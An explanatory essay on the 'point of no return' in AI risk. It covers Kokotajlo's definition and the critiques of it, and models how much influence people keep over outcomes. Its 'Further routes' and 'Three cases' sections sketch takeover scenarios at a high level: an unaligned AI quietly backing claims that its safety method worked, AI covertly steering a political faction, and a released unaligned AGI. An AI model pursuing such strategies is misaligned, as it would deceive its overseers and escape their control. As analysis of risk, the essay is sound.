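# The point of no return in the transition to advanced AI: what it means, whether it takes AI to reach it, and how it is forecast

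## What a point of no return is, and the terms the question needs

A point of no return is the time after which people can no longer do much to prevent a bad outcome. The outcome may come years later, and people may pass the point without noticing. The phrase comes from air navigation, where it means the place on a route beyond which an aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to its base. People now also use it for any irreversible step, such as setting off an explosion or signing a contract.

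In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the "point of no return" is the day on which people who want to make AI less dangerous lose most of their ability to do so. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed this use of the phrase in 2020, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*.

Whether such a day has passed depends on what people could still do, and two more terms help describe that. A group's available means are the actions we count as possible for it. Its influence is how much it could still change the probability of a good outcome through those actions. If none of them would change that probability, the group has no influence, whether the probability is high or low.

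### The turning point of an aircraft

Suppose an aircraft leaves its base with fuel for E hours. It flies out at a ground speed of O (speed over the ground, wind included) and would fly home at a ground speed of H. After t hours it is O × t kilometres from base, and the flight back would take O × t / H hours. The crew can get home only if both legs together fit within the fuel, so the last moment to turn is the value of t at which

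t + O × t / H = E, which gives t = E × H / (O + H).

*Point of No Return (PNR)* (2009), a short navigation tutorial, gives the same formula and adds that beyond this point the flight can continue only to its destination or an alternate airfield.

An aircraft with 10 hours of fuel flies at 400 km/h on the way out, against a headwind, and 600 km/h on the way home. It reaches the point of no return after 10 × 600 / (400 + 600) = 6 hours, when it is 2,400 km out and the way back takes the 4 hours that remain. A crew that turns half an hour later, at 2,600 km, has fuel for 2,100 km and comes down 500 km short of the runway. At the six-hour mark the engines run as before and two fifths of the fuel is still in the tanks, so the crew knows about the point only because somebody worked it out. In a flight plan from an airfield near Boston, shown on the pilots' website Code7700, the planning service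 put the point 1,161 nautical miles (about 2,150 km) out, and the crew marked it on the chart.

If the crew keeps one of the ten hours as a reserve, it has to turn back after 5 hours and 24 minutes. An undated guide, also titled *Point of No Return (PNR)*, includes a reserve by defining E as "safe endurance", the flying time that remains after subtracting a minimum quantity of fuel. It also lists an engine failure or a loss of cabin pressure after the turn among the things a crew may want to allow for.

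The point of no return also depends on where the crew could land. If there is a usable runway on the route, 1,000 km from base, the same aircraft with its full ten hours of fuel can turn back as late as 7 hours into the flight. It is then 2,800 km out and needs 3 hours to fly the 1,800 km back to that runway.

On most flights, passing the point of no return is routine. The crew can no longer go home, but they land at the destination as planned. In debates about catastrophe, only bad options remain after the point of no return. The flight example fits this meaning if the destination is an island 3,600 km out, nine hours away, with no other runway in reach. Seven hours into the flight, fog closes the island and stays, and the plane crashes at hour 10. Turning back would have helped only until hour 6, when the crew had no reason to do it.

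### Existential catastrophe, with and without deaths

In the AI debate, the bad outcome is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), classifies risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, for example, and a genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

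Permanence matters more than the death toll in deciding whether a catastrophe is existential. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as a horrible but endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and then stopped progress for good, would count as existential even if it killed nobody.

Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs". In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops beyond its present condition. In a "shriek", it does develop, but into a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. His account of whimpers comes close to the idea of a point of no return, although he did not use the phrase there. A whimper might take a very long time to play out, but near-term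 choices could decide whether it starts. Once under way, it might be impossible to stop, so preventing the first steps may be the only feasible remedy.

Bostrom (2013) later replaced these names with four plainer classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Flawed realization means that humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches it without such flaws but then loses its prospects through some later development.

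Flawed realization is the class most relevant to AI. One of Bostrom's examples is a future in which machines replace biological minds but are not conscious, leaving a rich and capable world with nobody to enjoy it. Another possibility is a civilisation that starts out excellently but on foundations that cannot last, so people could live well for a long time after its decline had become certain.

By "irremediably" Bostrom means that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. Applying his definition of the catastrophe therefore requires a judgement about what people would be able to do. It also requires a value judgement, as he acknowledges, because people have to decide what counts as a dismal future. Two people who agree on every fact could still disagree on whether humanity has lost most of its potential.

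Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford when his book *The Precipice* came out in 2020, uses a shorter definition. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode about the book, he calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". He asks listeners to picture all the futures that humanity could still bring about, and takes its potential to be the value of the best ones realistically within reach. Extinction shrinks the set to a single future in which humans make no more choices. A collapse of civilisation without recovery leaves a few meagre ones, and a dystopia with no way out leaves humanity stuck in a bad corner of the set. Ord notes that the people alive at the time need not suffer. If everyone disappeared painlessly at the end of a natural life and no generation followed, that would meet his definition. (He thinks almost all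 realistic cases would be terrible for those living through them.)

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's 2002 version of the definition for setting the bar unnecessarily high, so that it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering but that humanity survives. This is only partly right, because Bostrom does count a disaster that people survive if the damage is permanent. The objection to his priorities still holds, because his scheme ranks a world war from which humanity recovers below a painless but permanent stagnation, and many people would disagree with that ranking.

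The dispute matters less to the idea of a point of no return than one might expect, because one can ask of any bad outcome, existential or not, when people could last have prevented it. But one has to specify the outcome, since the last date for preventing a war may differ from the last date for preventing extinction.

### The time of action and the time of the event

If a catastrophe consists in the loss of potential, it may happen before anybody dies. Ord drew this conclusion in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview published on 7 March 2020 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He explained that his estimate of a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact covers extinction, collapse without recovery, and cases such as climate change, where the effects arrive so late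 that humanity may be past the point of no return well before it feels them. He said that people should attend to "the time of action", when they can still do something, rather than the time when the event takes place. Kokotajlo quoted this remark later that year to support his own argument about AI.

Ord then gave Wiblin and colleagues the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. The critical time is the last date on which people could have launched a programme to deflect it, begun to store enough food, or started work on food substitutes. On his definition, the existential catastrophe happens on that date, before the impact.

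How early the date falls depends on the means available. Ord says in the same interview that none of the known methods of deflection would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction. An asteroid 10 km across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 km across and is about a thousand times as hard to push off course. People would have to invent a new method and then build it. If the warning came too late for that, the last useful date would depend on how fast they could fill the storehouses.

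Ord's way of dating the catastrophe works well when the outcome is practically certain once nobody can act, but less well when the outcome still depends on chance. Suppose astronomers give an object an even chance of hitting Earth, and nobody can deflect it or survive the impact. Humanity has no influence over the outcome, so it has passed its point of no return, but the object may still miss and leave humanity's potential intact. Ord is also speaking of humanity as a whole, and a smaller group may lose its influence while others keep theirs. For both reasons, it is clearer to use "point of no return" for a loss of influence and "existential catastrophe" for a loss of potential, even though the two will often happen at the same time.

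### AI takeover and the terms around it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Bostrom gave an early example of how alignment might fail, in which someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

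In an AI takeover, AI systems come to hold decisive power over the world against human wishes. Kokotajlo describes the obvious sense of the phrase as an AI or group of AIs being firmly in political control, ordering humans about and having a monopoly on violence. Ord used an analogy to explain to Wiblin and colleagues why a takeover could happen. Humans decide what becomes of blackbirds and orangutans because of cognitive abilities that only humans have, and something more intelligent than humanity would end that advantage. Ord put the chance of people creating something that intelligent within the century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future at 20%, for an overall chance of 10%. He described the 10% as the chance of losing control of the future in a bad way, so it measures the risk of losing control, even if the worst consequences come later.

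A takeover in this sense would be a political event, and a historian could date it at least roughly. The last date for preventing it is harder to find, because it depends on how long the countermeasures take. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover is due in ten years and that only a programme of alignment research could prevent it. The research would take six years and AI developers would need another year to adopt the results, so the programme has to begin by the end of year 3. If nobody has begun it by then, the takeover can no longer be prevented, even though until year 10 elections and markets will carry on and no AI system will command an army. In the same way, the aircraft could no longer reach its base after six and a half hours, although it still had 35% of its fuel.

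Like research, persuasion takes time. Other developers may be close to building dangerous systems, and Kokotajlo points out that there may be too little time left to convince them of the risk. He also expects opposition to any slowdown to grow as AI earns more money. If it does, a law that could have passed early may fail later.

The gap between the two dates could still be very short. If a quick countermeasure, such as shutting down the data centres that run the systems, stayed available and effective until the end, people could prevent the takeover up to the day before it happened.

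## The definition: the day AI risk can no longer be much reduced

Kokotajlo's October 2020 post came out of conversations about careers. People planning to work on AI safety want to know how soon advanced AI will arrive. If it will arrive soon, a plan that takes many years to produce results looks like a bad idea, because AI may have taken over by then. Kokotajlo thought this reasoning used the wrong deadline, and he had explained why so often that he wrote the post as a reference.

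He instead proposed as the deadline "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He added that this day might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) listed some candidates for the day. It could come as late as when an unaligned AI builds swarms of nanobots, but he thought it would probably come much earlier, such as when somebody deploys the AI, when its training ends, or years before that, when less advanced systems cause things to go badly wrong. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021), he expected the point to fall within a few years of "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His case for an early date rests mainly on scenarios, so its strength depends on how plausible they are.

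### The wording

The "we" in the definition are the people trying to reduce AI risk, who were few in 2020. In the December post, Kokotajlo described the opposition an unaligned AI would have faced at the time as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos that likes to write blog posts". When LessWrong users later reviewed the original post, one objected that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had at least tied it to a "we", which could be a group or even a single person.

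He also told the reviewer that he measures the loss against the influence the group has now. Suppose a group could have cut the risk by 20 percentage points if it had started in 2000, but by 2020 could cut it by only 5. For somebody making plans in 2020, the fall from 20 to 5 does not count toward Kokotajlo's point of no return, which comes when the group has lost most of its remaining ability to cut the risk by 5 points.

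Taken literally, "lose the ability" also covers the case where people have already removed most of the risk. If researchers solved alignment and every developer adopted the solution, the risk might fall from 20% to 0.1%, and after that nobody could reduce it much further. Kokotajlo clearly does not mean this, because he speaks of the date when it is "too late". The definition should therefore also require that the risk is still high when people lose the ability to reduce it much.

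Kokotajlo doesn't put a number on "significantly", and his wording shifts. He opens the post by defining the point of no return as when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. In the conclusion he describes it as having "significantly less influence" than before, and in the December post as losing "most of our ability". Suppose a group can cut the risk by 10 percentage points now, but only by 7 after one year, 4 after two and 0.2 after three. The group has significantly less influence after one year and has lost most of its ability after two. But taking 4 points off the chance of an existential catastrophe would still be a significant reduction, so under the opening definition the point of no return comes only in the third year.

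Ord's estimates suggest how much humanity as a whole might change the risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, would be about one in three if people mostly kept ignoring it. His estimate of one in six assumes some response, and he thought a serious effort could remove nearly all of the risk. If he is right, humanity can still change its chances by about 33 percentage points, but a few hundred researchers would control only a small part of that.

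The post never defines "AI risk", and its title mentions only takeover. Kokotajlo's later examples include people using AI to build weapons, so he seems to have meant something broader. Which risks count affects the date of the point of no return. If half of the risk came from unaligned AGI and half from AI-designed weapons, a group that lost all influence over the AGI could still try to reduce the risk from the weapons.

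"The day" is a simplification. Kokotajlo wrote that influence might disappear over several years, and that this might already have started. By December he thought a gradual loss was more likely than a sudden one.

### Three cases, and how final they are

In one of the post's three examples, a developer has built a superhuman AGI that nobody knows how to align, and keeps it "in its box", without free access to the outside world. Other developers will soon build and deploy their own. No AI has been let loose yet, and conquering the world might take years, but there is too little time to convince the other developers of the risk, and people could use only an unaligned AGI of their own against the rivals' AGI.

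This case is final if reaching an agreement to hold back takes longer than the rivals need to catch up. If the rivals are 12 months behind and an agreement would take 18, it would come six months too late. If a frightening demonstration of the boxed system cut the talks to nine months, the agreement would come in time. Researchers might also work out how to align the system in time. Kokotajlo rules out such escapes by assumption, and given his assumptions the case does look final, because nobody could call back an unaligned AGI that had been released and that nobody could oppose.

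Another of his examples involves no AGI. Narrow AI systems, each good at a limited range of tasks, have spread through the economy and begun to drive a slow takeoff. Their capabilities are improving much faster than alignment techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow progress or keep AIs out of positions of power. No AI has taken over, and alignment research can continue, but it is too late to win the political fight. People wish they had built a movement while the opposition was weaker.

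"Much harder" describes this case better than "final", because political opposition can collapse. Kokotajlo lists "warning shots", smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one, among the things that matter most about a takeoff. A bad enough accident could turn opinion against the industry within weeks, so the political option is gone for good only if no such accident comes in time or the industry is strong enough to survive it.

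Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, still works on the political option. On a Lawfare podcast he presented *AI 2040: Plan A*, a set of policies for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. When a policy's chances of adoption keep changing, it is hard to name the day they became hopeless.

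AI has advanced least in his remaining example, where it is not yet very capable at anything except persuasion. Persuasion tools have ruined what he calls "collective epistemology", the ways a society works out together what is true. Factions with more money and data have the better tools, and public debate has become so tribal that AI companies and governments will not listen to AI safety advocates or take AI risk seriously, although dangerous AI may still be many years away. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the AI safety community itself falls apart or becomes worse at finding the truth.

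Whether the collapse of public debate is a point of no return depends on whether the debate recovers before dangerous AI arrives. If recovery takes 15 years and dangerous AI arrives in 10, the advocates cannot regain a public hearing in time, and the collapse is a point of no return. If dangerous AI arrives in 30 years, the collapse is a setback that leaves them 15 years. People living through the collapse could not tell which it was. A dissolved community could also be replaced, at least in principle, if other people took up the work.

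Kokotajlo does not seem to require strict finality. In the December post he draws a comparison with the world in 1700, when European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He suggests that the world had by then passed a point of no return on whose culture and values would dominate, and that non-Westerners could do little about it. He then softens this, saying a change of course in 1700 would at least have been "a lot harder" than in 1000 or 1500. The softer version fits the history better, since nearly all of the colonies eventually became independent, though much of what conquest destroyed never came back. It is also enough for someone choosing a career, who needs to know when her work would stop making much difference.

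### Further routes

The December post lists more routes to a point of no return. In one, an unaligned AI wins without an army, by neutralising the people who would oppose it. The method its developers used to make it safe has failed, but the authorities don't know this. Respected people are already saying that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, so the AI only has to support them. If it succeeds, the developers add no further safeguards, and delay benefits the AI. Humans could do much the same with a less capable system if a company or government project that dismissed AI risk used its latest tools to win the argument. In both cases, an audit or a leak could reopen the debate while the AI was still weak enough to restrain.

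An AI might also gain political or military power while it is still too expensive for ordinary work. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs a million dollars a day to run. Few employers could use it to replace workers, but it could come to control a political faction from behind the scenes. He notes that Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, though he grants that wars often take longer. The faction's opponents could still remove it from power at first, but this would become impossible as its hold grew.

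Another danger is that AI tools could make weapons of mass destruction easy to build. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* is a thought experiment in which computers suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. Engineers could then run simulations with a million times more computation, while a search program generated 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo thought that such tools would make it much easier for minor nations and non-state groups to build these weapons. It would then no longer be possible to limit the weapons to a few countries or groups, even if nobody had used one yet.

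Suppose each actor with such a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 20 actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 18%, and a treaty that halved each actor's chance would reduce it to about 10%. With 1,000 actors, the chance is above 99.9%, and the same treaty would reduce it only to 99.3%. The treaty is still possible, but it would barely reduce the risk. This is a loss of influence in Kokotajlo's sense, and it would be hard to reverse because people cannot unlearn how to build a weapon. But they could still control the materials or develop defences. Kokotajlo also believes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, and none has done so, which suggests that the spread of a capability does not by itself guarantee a catastrophe.

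He also describes a "sonic boom" in research tools, in which each generation speeds up the development of the next until new tools arrive faster than the world can absorb the old ones. A new tool might then push the world past the point of no return so soon after its invention that people have no time to respond.

Kokotajlo argues that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one leads to an early point of no return. If five independent routes each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 41%. But his routes overlap. Using AI to win arguments, for example, plays a part in at least three of them, so the combined chance would be lower than if the routes were independent.

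### The career decision in numbers

Suppose the point of no return comes in year 4 and the takeover in year 8. A student can start work on AI safety now, or she can train first and start in year 6. Assume training makes her five times as productive, and count a year of untrained work as one unit.

If she treats the takeover as her deadline, training looks better because it gives her two years of work at five units a year, or 10 units, compared with 8 for starting now. If she uses the point of no return instead, starting now gives her 4 units and training gives her none, because she finishes training two years too late.

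Her work may keep some of its value after year 4, since a point of no return need not end all influence. If it keeps a tenth of its value, training is worth 1 unit and starting now is worth 4.4. Training is worth more only if work after that point keeps more than two thirds of its value, and in that case the group would hardly have lost most of its ability to reduce AI risk.

The student still has a reason to train. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord found that some kinds of work on existential risk are more valuable early and others late, and he recommended more early work on self-improvement, growth and setting the right course. The student's training is self-improvement, but it helps only if she has enough time left to use it.

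She also does not know the date. Suppose the point of no return comes either in year 4 or in year 12. If it comes in year 12, training gives her six years at five units each, or 30 units, and starting now gives her 12. On average, training is then the better choice unless the chance of the early date is above about 82%. With a 70% chance of the early date, for example, she can expect 9 units from training and 6.4 from starting now. So even someone who thinks the point of no return will probably come before she finishes may do better to train. Kokotajlo's argument gives her an earlier deadline to plan around, but it does not rule out long plans. (He later added that a decision about graduate school should also allow for other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics.)

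## No return for whom, and by what means?

Zack M. Davis accepted the main claim of the post *The date of AI Takeover* but objected, in the forum LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, that a point of no return makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. In his view, the post treats the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it belongs to the plans of whoever wants to prevent the outcome.

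In Davis's example, somebody drops a 1 kg ball, which gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. When it becomes too late to keep the ball off the ground depends on what there is to catch it with. If the only tool is a net that holds as long as the ball's momentum (mass times speed) stays below X, the point of no return comes X / 9.8 seconds after the drop. With a net that tears at 19.6 kg·m/s, it comes after 2 seconds, and with one that tears at 29.4 kg·m/s, after 3 seconds. Someone deciding how strong a net to buy therefore can't start from the point of no return, because it depends on the net they choose.

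If the ball falls from 30 metres, it lands after about 2.5 seconds. The weaker net becomes useless half a second before that, but the stronger one would still hold the ball just above the ground.

The same is true of the takeover in year 10 from the first section, which a seven-year research effort could prevent if it began by the end of year 3. Suppose that a treaty or a shutdown of the data centres could also prevent it, and that the treaty would take four years to negotiate and enforce and the shutdown would take a week. Work on the treaty could then start as late as the end of year 6, and the shutdown could start as late as a week before the takeover. A funder who hears only that the point of no return is in year 3 might give up on the treaty at that point, when there would still be three years left to start it.

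### Who "we" are

Kokotajlo replied that he had tied the point of no return to a "we", and another user agreed with him. Kokotajlo also thought most readers already knew the point was relative, and that a paragraph about it would not have improved the post much.

The group must be named because two groups facing the same danger can reach their points of no return at different times. Suppose an official can halt a dangerous project, which would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. Some researchers can raise the chance that she does so by 10 percentage points, so their influence amounts to a 2-point reduction in risk. If she stops listening to them, they lose all of that influence and have passed their point of no return, but humanity has not, because she can still halt the project. Kokotajlo's example of a ruined public debate is a loss of this kind, at least at first.

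The group may also gain or lose members. If "we" means the few hundred people who worked on AI risk in 2020, they could lose their influence while a large government takes up their cause. If "we" means anyone trying to reduce AI risk, the same events would greatly increase the group's influence. A student choosing a career should consider her own influence, while someone asking whether humanity can still avoid a catastrophe should count everyone's.

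But specifying the group isn't enough to fix a date, since the same researchers could have three years left for one plan and six for another. Davis's objection was about the means as well as the person using them, and the word "we" specifies only who is acting.

### Means that nobody knows how to use

Deciding which actions count as available is hard. A third user in the review of *The date of AI Takeover* pointed out that in an extreme sense people always "could" type in the code of a friendly superintelligence. Nobody knows what that code is, but if typing it counted as an available action, there would be basically no point of no return.

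Suppose a switch that would stop a catastrophe is locked in a safe with a million possible combinations, and there is an hour left. Trying a combination takes ten seconds. Anyone in the room could physically open the safe on the first try, but because they don't know the combination, they can only guess 360 times, which gives them a 0.036% chance of opening it. That chance is the sensible measure of their influence.

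After 50 minutes, a former owner of the safe phones with two of the three numbers in its combination. That leaves 100 possible combinations. The people in the room can try 60 of them in the remaining ten minutes, so their chance of opening the safe is now 60%. They have more than a thousand times as much influence as they had at the start, even though they have much less time.

People who worry about AI may be in a similar position. They have to prepare for systems that nobody has built yet, and they will know more about how to prepare once the systems exist. This counts against the view that their influence can only decline over time.

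But new knowledge adds less to people's influence if they can see it coming. If the people in the room knew from the start that there was a 10% chance of the phone call, their influence was already about 6%, because they could plan to wait for it. More generally, a group that does nothing cannot expect its total influence to rise on average, because waiting to learn more and then acting was always one of its options. Its influence can still rise by surprise, and an hour of work can become more useful as people learn what to work on. So the prospect of learning is a reason to postpone certain kinds of work, but not a reason to expect more influence overall later.

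### A loss that may have begun long ago

Davis also doubted that any single event marks the end of people's influence. He argued that influence in the real world is so complicated that a clear point of no return would be surprising and need an explanation. In his view, someone who is pessimistic about alignment and expects AGI soon should think that most of the loss has already happened, some of it when OpenAI was founded and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment. Davis traced the losses back to the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection. In another comment, a reader suggested that if AI cannot be aligned at all, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage described his mechanical computer.

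Davis thought the post treated a gradual loss of influence as an afterthought, when any "point" could only roughly approximate it. He said a future historian could record the exact day of the takeover, but to date the point of no return would have to work out what would have happened if people had acted differently in a vast number of ways.

Kokotajlo measures the loss against the influence people have today, so what the Greeks or Babbage's contemporaries could have done does not matter to him. In his account, the point of no return comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". He also offered to call the idea a "clarifying toy model" if he revised the post for a later stage of the review. The third user had already read it as a simplified model that separates people's ability to prevent an event from the event itself. Davis replied that an author who means a toy model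 should say so.

I(t), V(t) and the other symbols below make it easier to see how much these replies achieve.

### An exact version

Nobody in the exchange wrote the idea down as a formula. The version here is new, and neither Davis nor Kokotajlo should get the blame for it. Write V(t) for the best probability of a good outcome that a group can reach with its available means A from time t onwards, and B(t) for the probability if it does nothing more. Both depend on what people know at the time. The group's influence is the difference:

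I(t) = V(t) − B(t)

The point of no return is the first time after which I(t) stays below θ × I(0), where I(0) is today's influence and θ is a fraction we have to choose, such as a half or a fifth. As in the previous section, the risk must also still be high, meaning V(t) is low.

Suppose a good outcome has a probability of 70% if the group does nothing and 80% if it does its best, so its influence is 10 percentage points. If this falls by 40% a year, 6 points are left after one year, 3.6 after two, 2.2 after three and 1.3 after four. The group then passes its point of no return in year 2 if θ is a half, and in year 4 if θ is a fifth. If the influence falls by only 20% a year, these dates become year 4 and year 8. Nothing special happens in the year of the crossing in any of these cases. The date comes from the choice of θ, as Davis would expect.

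The formula also shows a problem with measuring the loss against the influence people have "now". In year 3, the group has 2.2 points left. If it takes this as its new baseline, its influence drops below half of that, 1.1 points, in year 5. A group that resets the baseline every year will always find its point of no return two years ahead, however little it can still do. Kokotajlo's reply rules out the ancient Greeks, but it also makes it nearly impossible for anybody to find that the point has passed. This does little harm in career planning, where only the remaining influence matters. But anyone who compares a forecast from 2020 with one from 2026 has to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the influence the group had in 2020.

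A new option can make the date earlier, too. Suppose a group has one plan, worth 2 points, which it can carry out at any time in the next ten years. If θ is one half, its point of no return is at the end of year 10. It then discovers a second plan, worth 10 points, that works only if it acts within a year. Its influence is now 10 points, but after the first year it drops to 2, which is less than half. The point of no return has moved from year 10 to year 1, although the group is better off. A threshold in percentage points would avoid this but would suit small groups badly, since a single researcher may never have had even a hundredth of a point to lose. Keeping the fraction and stating how much influence remains after the date is simpler.

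Davis calls the date subjective, and he is right that it depends on choices about the group, its means, θ and the baseline. But once those choices are made, the answer no longer depends on anyone's taste. An aircraft's point of no return also depends on the reserve the crew wants to keep and the runways it is willing to use, yet a crew that gets it wrong still comes down in the sea. The date for AI is harder to calculate because nobody knows how to measure the probabilities in I(t), whereas an aircraft's fuel consumption can be calculated accurately.

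### A slope or a cliff

Whether a group's influence ends in an identifiable event depends on how many separate plans it has. Suppose a group has 20 small plans worth half a point each, and one expires every six months. Its influence falls steadily from 10 points to zero over ten years. Now suppose it has a single plan worth 10 points, such as persuading one company not to release a system. Its influence stays at 10 until the release and is zero afterwards, and people could reasonably say that everything went wrong that day. Davis's expectation of a gradual decline seems right for a broad movement that does many things, while Kokotajlo's case of the boxed AGI is closer to a sudden loss.

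The two can look alike to somebody making plans today. If the release is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, the group's expected influence is 9 points after one year, 8 after two, and so on, as with the 20 small plans. The student choosing between work and training could use the same curve for both. One difference is that a group facing a cliff benefits from finding out the date. If it learned that the release was four years away, it could spend three years preparing without losing any influence, whereas with the 20 small plans it would have lost three points by then.

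### A dip that recovers

Under the formula, a crossing counts only if influence then stays below the threshold, so nobody can confirm one on the day it happens. Here are two possible histories of the same group, with its influence in percentage points.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a recovery | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| With a recovery | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

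With θ at a half, the group passes its point of no return in year 2 in the history without a recovery. In the other history, researchers find an inexpensive way to test AI systems for hidden aims in year 4, and the group doesn't pass the point until year 6. The two histories are identical up to year 3, so a member of the group who says in year 3 that it has been too late for a year has the same evidence in both, but is right only in the first.

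She can estimate how likely a recovery is. Suppose she gives the discovery a 20% chance. The expected influence in year 4 is then 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3 points, the same as in year 3. The two are equal because the year 3 figure already includes the chance that the discovery will come and that the group will use it. The best she can say in year 3 is that there is an 80% chance the group has passed the point of no return, and that it still has 3 points of influence. She should use the 3 points to decide whether to go on working. A group that disbanded because of the 80% would give up the influence it would have if the discovery came.

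Political will can produce the same kind of dip, as can public interest in AI safety.

### How climate science gets a year

In *The point of no return for climate action* (*Earth System Dynamics*, 2018), Aengenheyster and colleagues calculate a point of no return, the latest year in which people can start to cut emissions and still keep global warming below a given limit with a given probability. That year is later if people can cut emissions faster, and earlier if they accept less risk of exceeding the limit.

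A much simpler calculation, with invented round numbers, shows why. Suppose the world emits the same amount every year until the cuts begin, and emissions then fall in a straight line to zero over D years. During the cuts the world emits half as much as it would have without them, which is D/2 years' worth at today's rate. If the limit allows a total of C years' worth from today, the cuts have to begin within

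T = C − D/2 years.

Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, so C depends on how much risk people accept. For example, it might be 30 years' worth if they accept a one in three chance of exceeding the limit, 22 for a one in ten chance, and 15 for one in a hundred.

| Accepted risk of missing the limit | Latest start if the cuts take 40 years | Latest start if the cuts take 20 years |
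|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | in 10 years | in 20 years |
| 1 in 10 | in 2 years | in 12 years |
| 1 in 100 | 5 years ago | in 5 years |

In this table, the point of no return for the same planet on the same day ranges from 5 years in the past to 20 years in the future, so a politician who says "it is too late" and one who says "we have 20 years" could both be quoting it correctly. Cutting emissions twice as fast moves the point ten years later in every row.

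The method meets Davis's objection about the net because people must state the means (how fast they can cut emissions) before they can calculate a year. It also fixes a target, which allows a definite date even though influence is lost gradually. Cuts that start a year after the date still reduce warming and might keep it below the limit. After the date, people can no longer reach a certain level of safety, but they may keep most of their influence over the climate. In the formula, the date marks a threshold for V(t), the best probability within reach, rather than for I(t).

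One could choose a target for AI in the same way, such as a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and ask for the last year in which a given policy could still reach it. But there is no adequate model for calculating that year. Climate scientists can measure emissions and have a physical theory that links them to temperature, whereas nobody has a comparable theory that links, say, the number of alignment researchers to the probability of a takeover.

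*If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post from March 2023, compares events that people might forecast and raises two objections to the point of no return. People's ability to reduce the risk may decline gradually rather than end at a threshold, and any forecast of the point has to rely on forecasts of narrower events. The post also suggests that a good target for a forecast might depend only on the properties of the AI systems. The point of no return is far from meeting this criterion, since two groups watching the same AI system can reach their points of no return at different dates.

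### Planning without a date

In September 2022, Kokotajlo published a post titled *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR stands for "point of no return"), which suggests he was no longer satisfied with the original idea. To answer Davis's objection, a replacement would have to specify the means it assumes, and it should work without a threshold.

"Leverage" is one quantity that does both. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, defines it as the expected impact of a strategy if AGI arrives at a particular time. People deciding when to spend resources should consider both the leverage in each scenario and how likely the scenario is.

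Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 3 years, a 50% chance that it arrives in 10 and a 30% chance that it arrives in 25. Suppose also that a strategy would reduce the risk by 3 percentage points in the earliest scenario, 2 in the middle one and half a point in the latest. Multiplying each reduction by its probability gives 0.6, 1.0 and 0.15 points. The earliest scenario has only a fifth of the probability but about a third of the expected impact, so it deserves more attention than its probability suggests. With another strategy, such as founding a university department, the latest scenario might have the largest expected impact. This calculation doesn't require choosing a year when it becomes "too late", and the strategy is part of the definition.

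*Timelines to what?* uses leverage-weighted numbers to discuss whether people in AI safety should take a master's degree. It argues that the most urgent time may be over before the extra skill becomes useful, so it is better to start work now with less skill. It does not advise everyone against the degree. It also mentions the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that people think about timelines to "the crucial year", but adds that the important decisions might take much more or less than a year.

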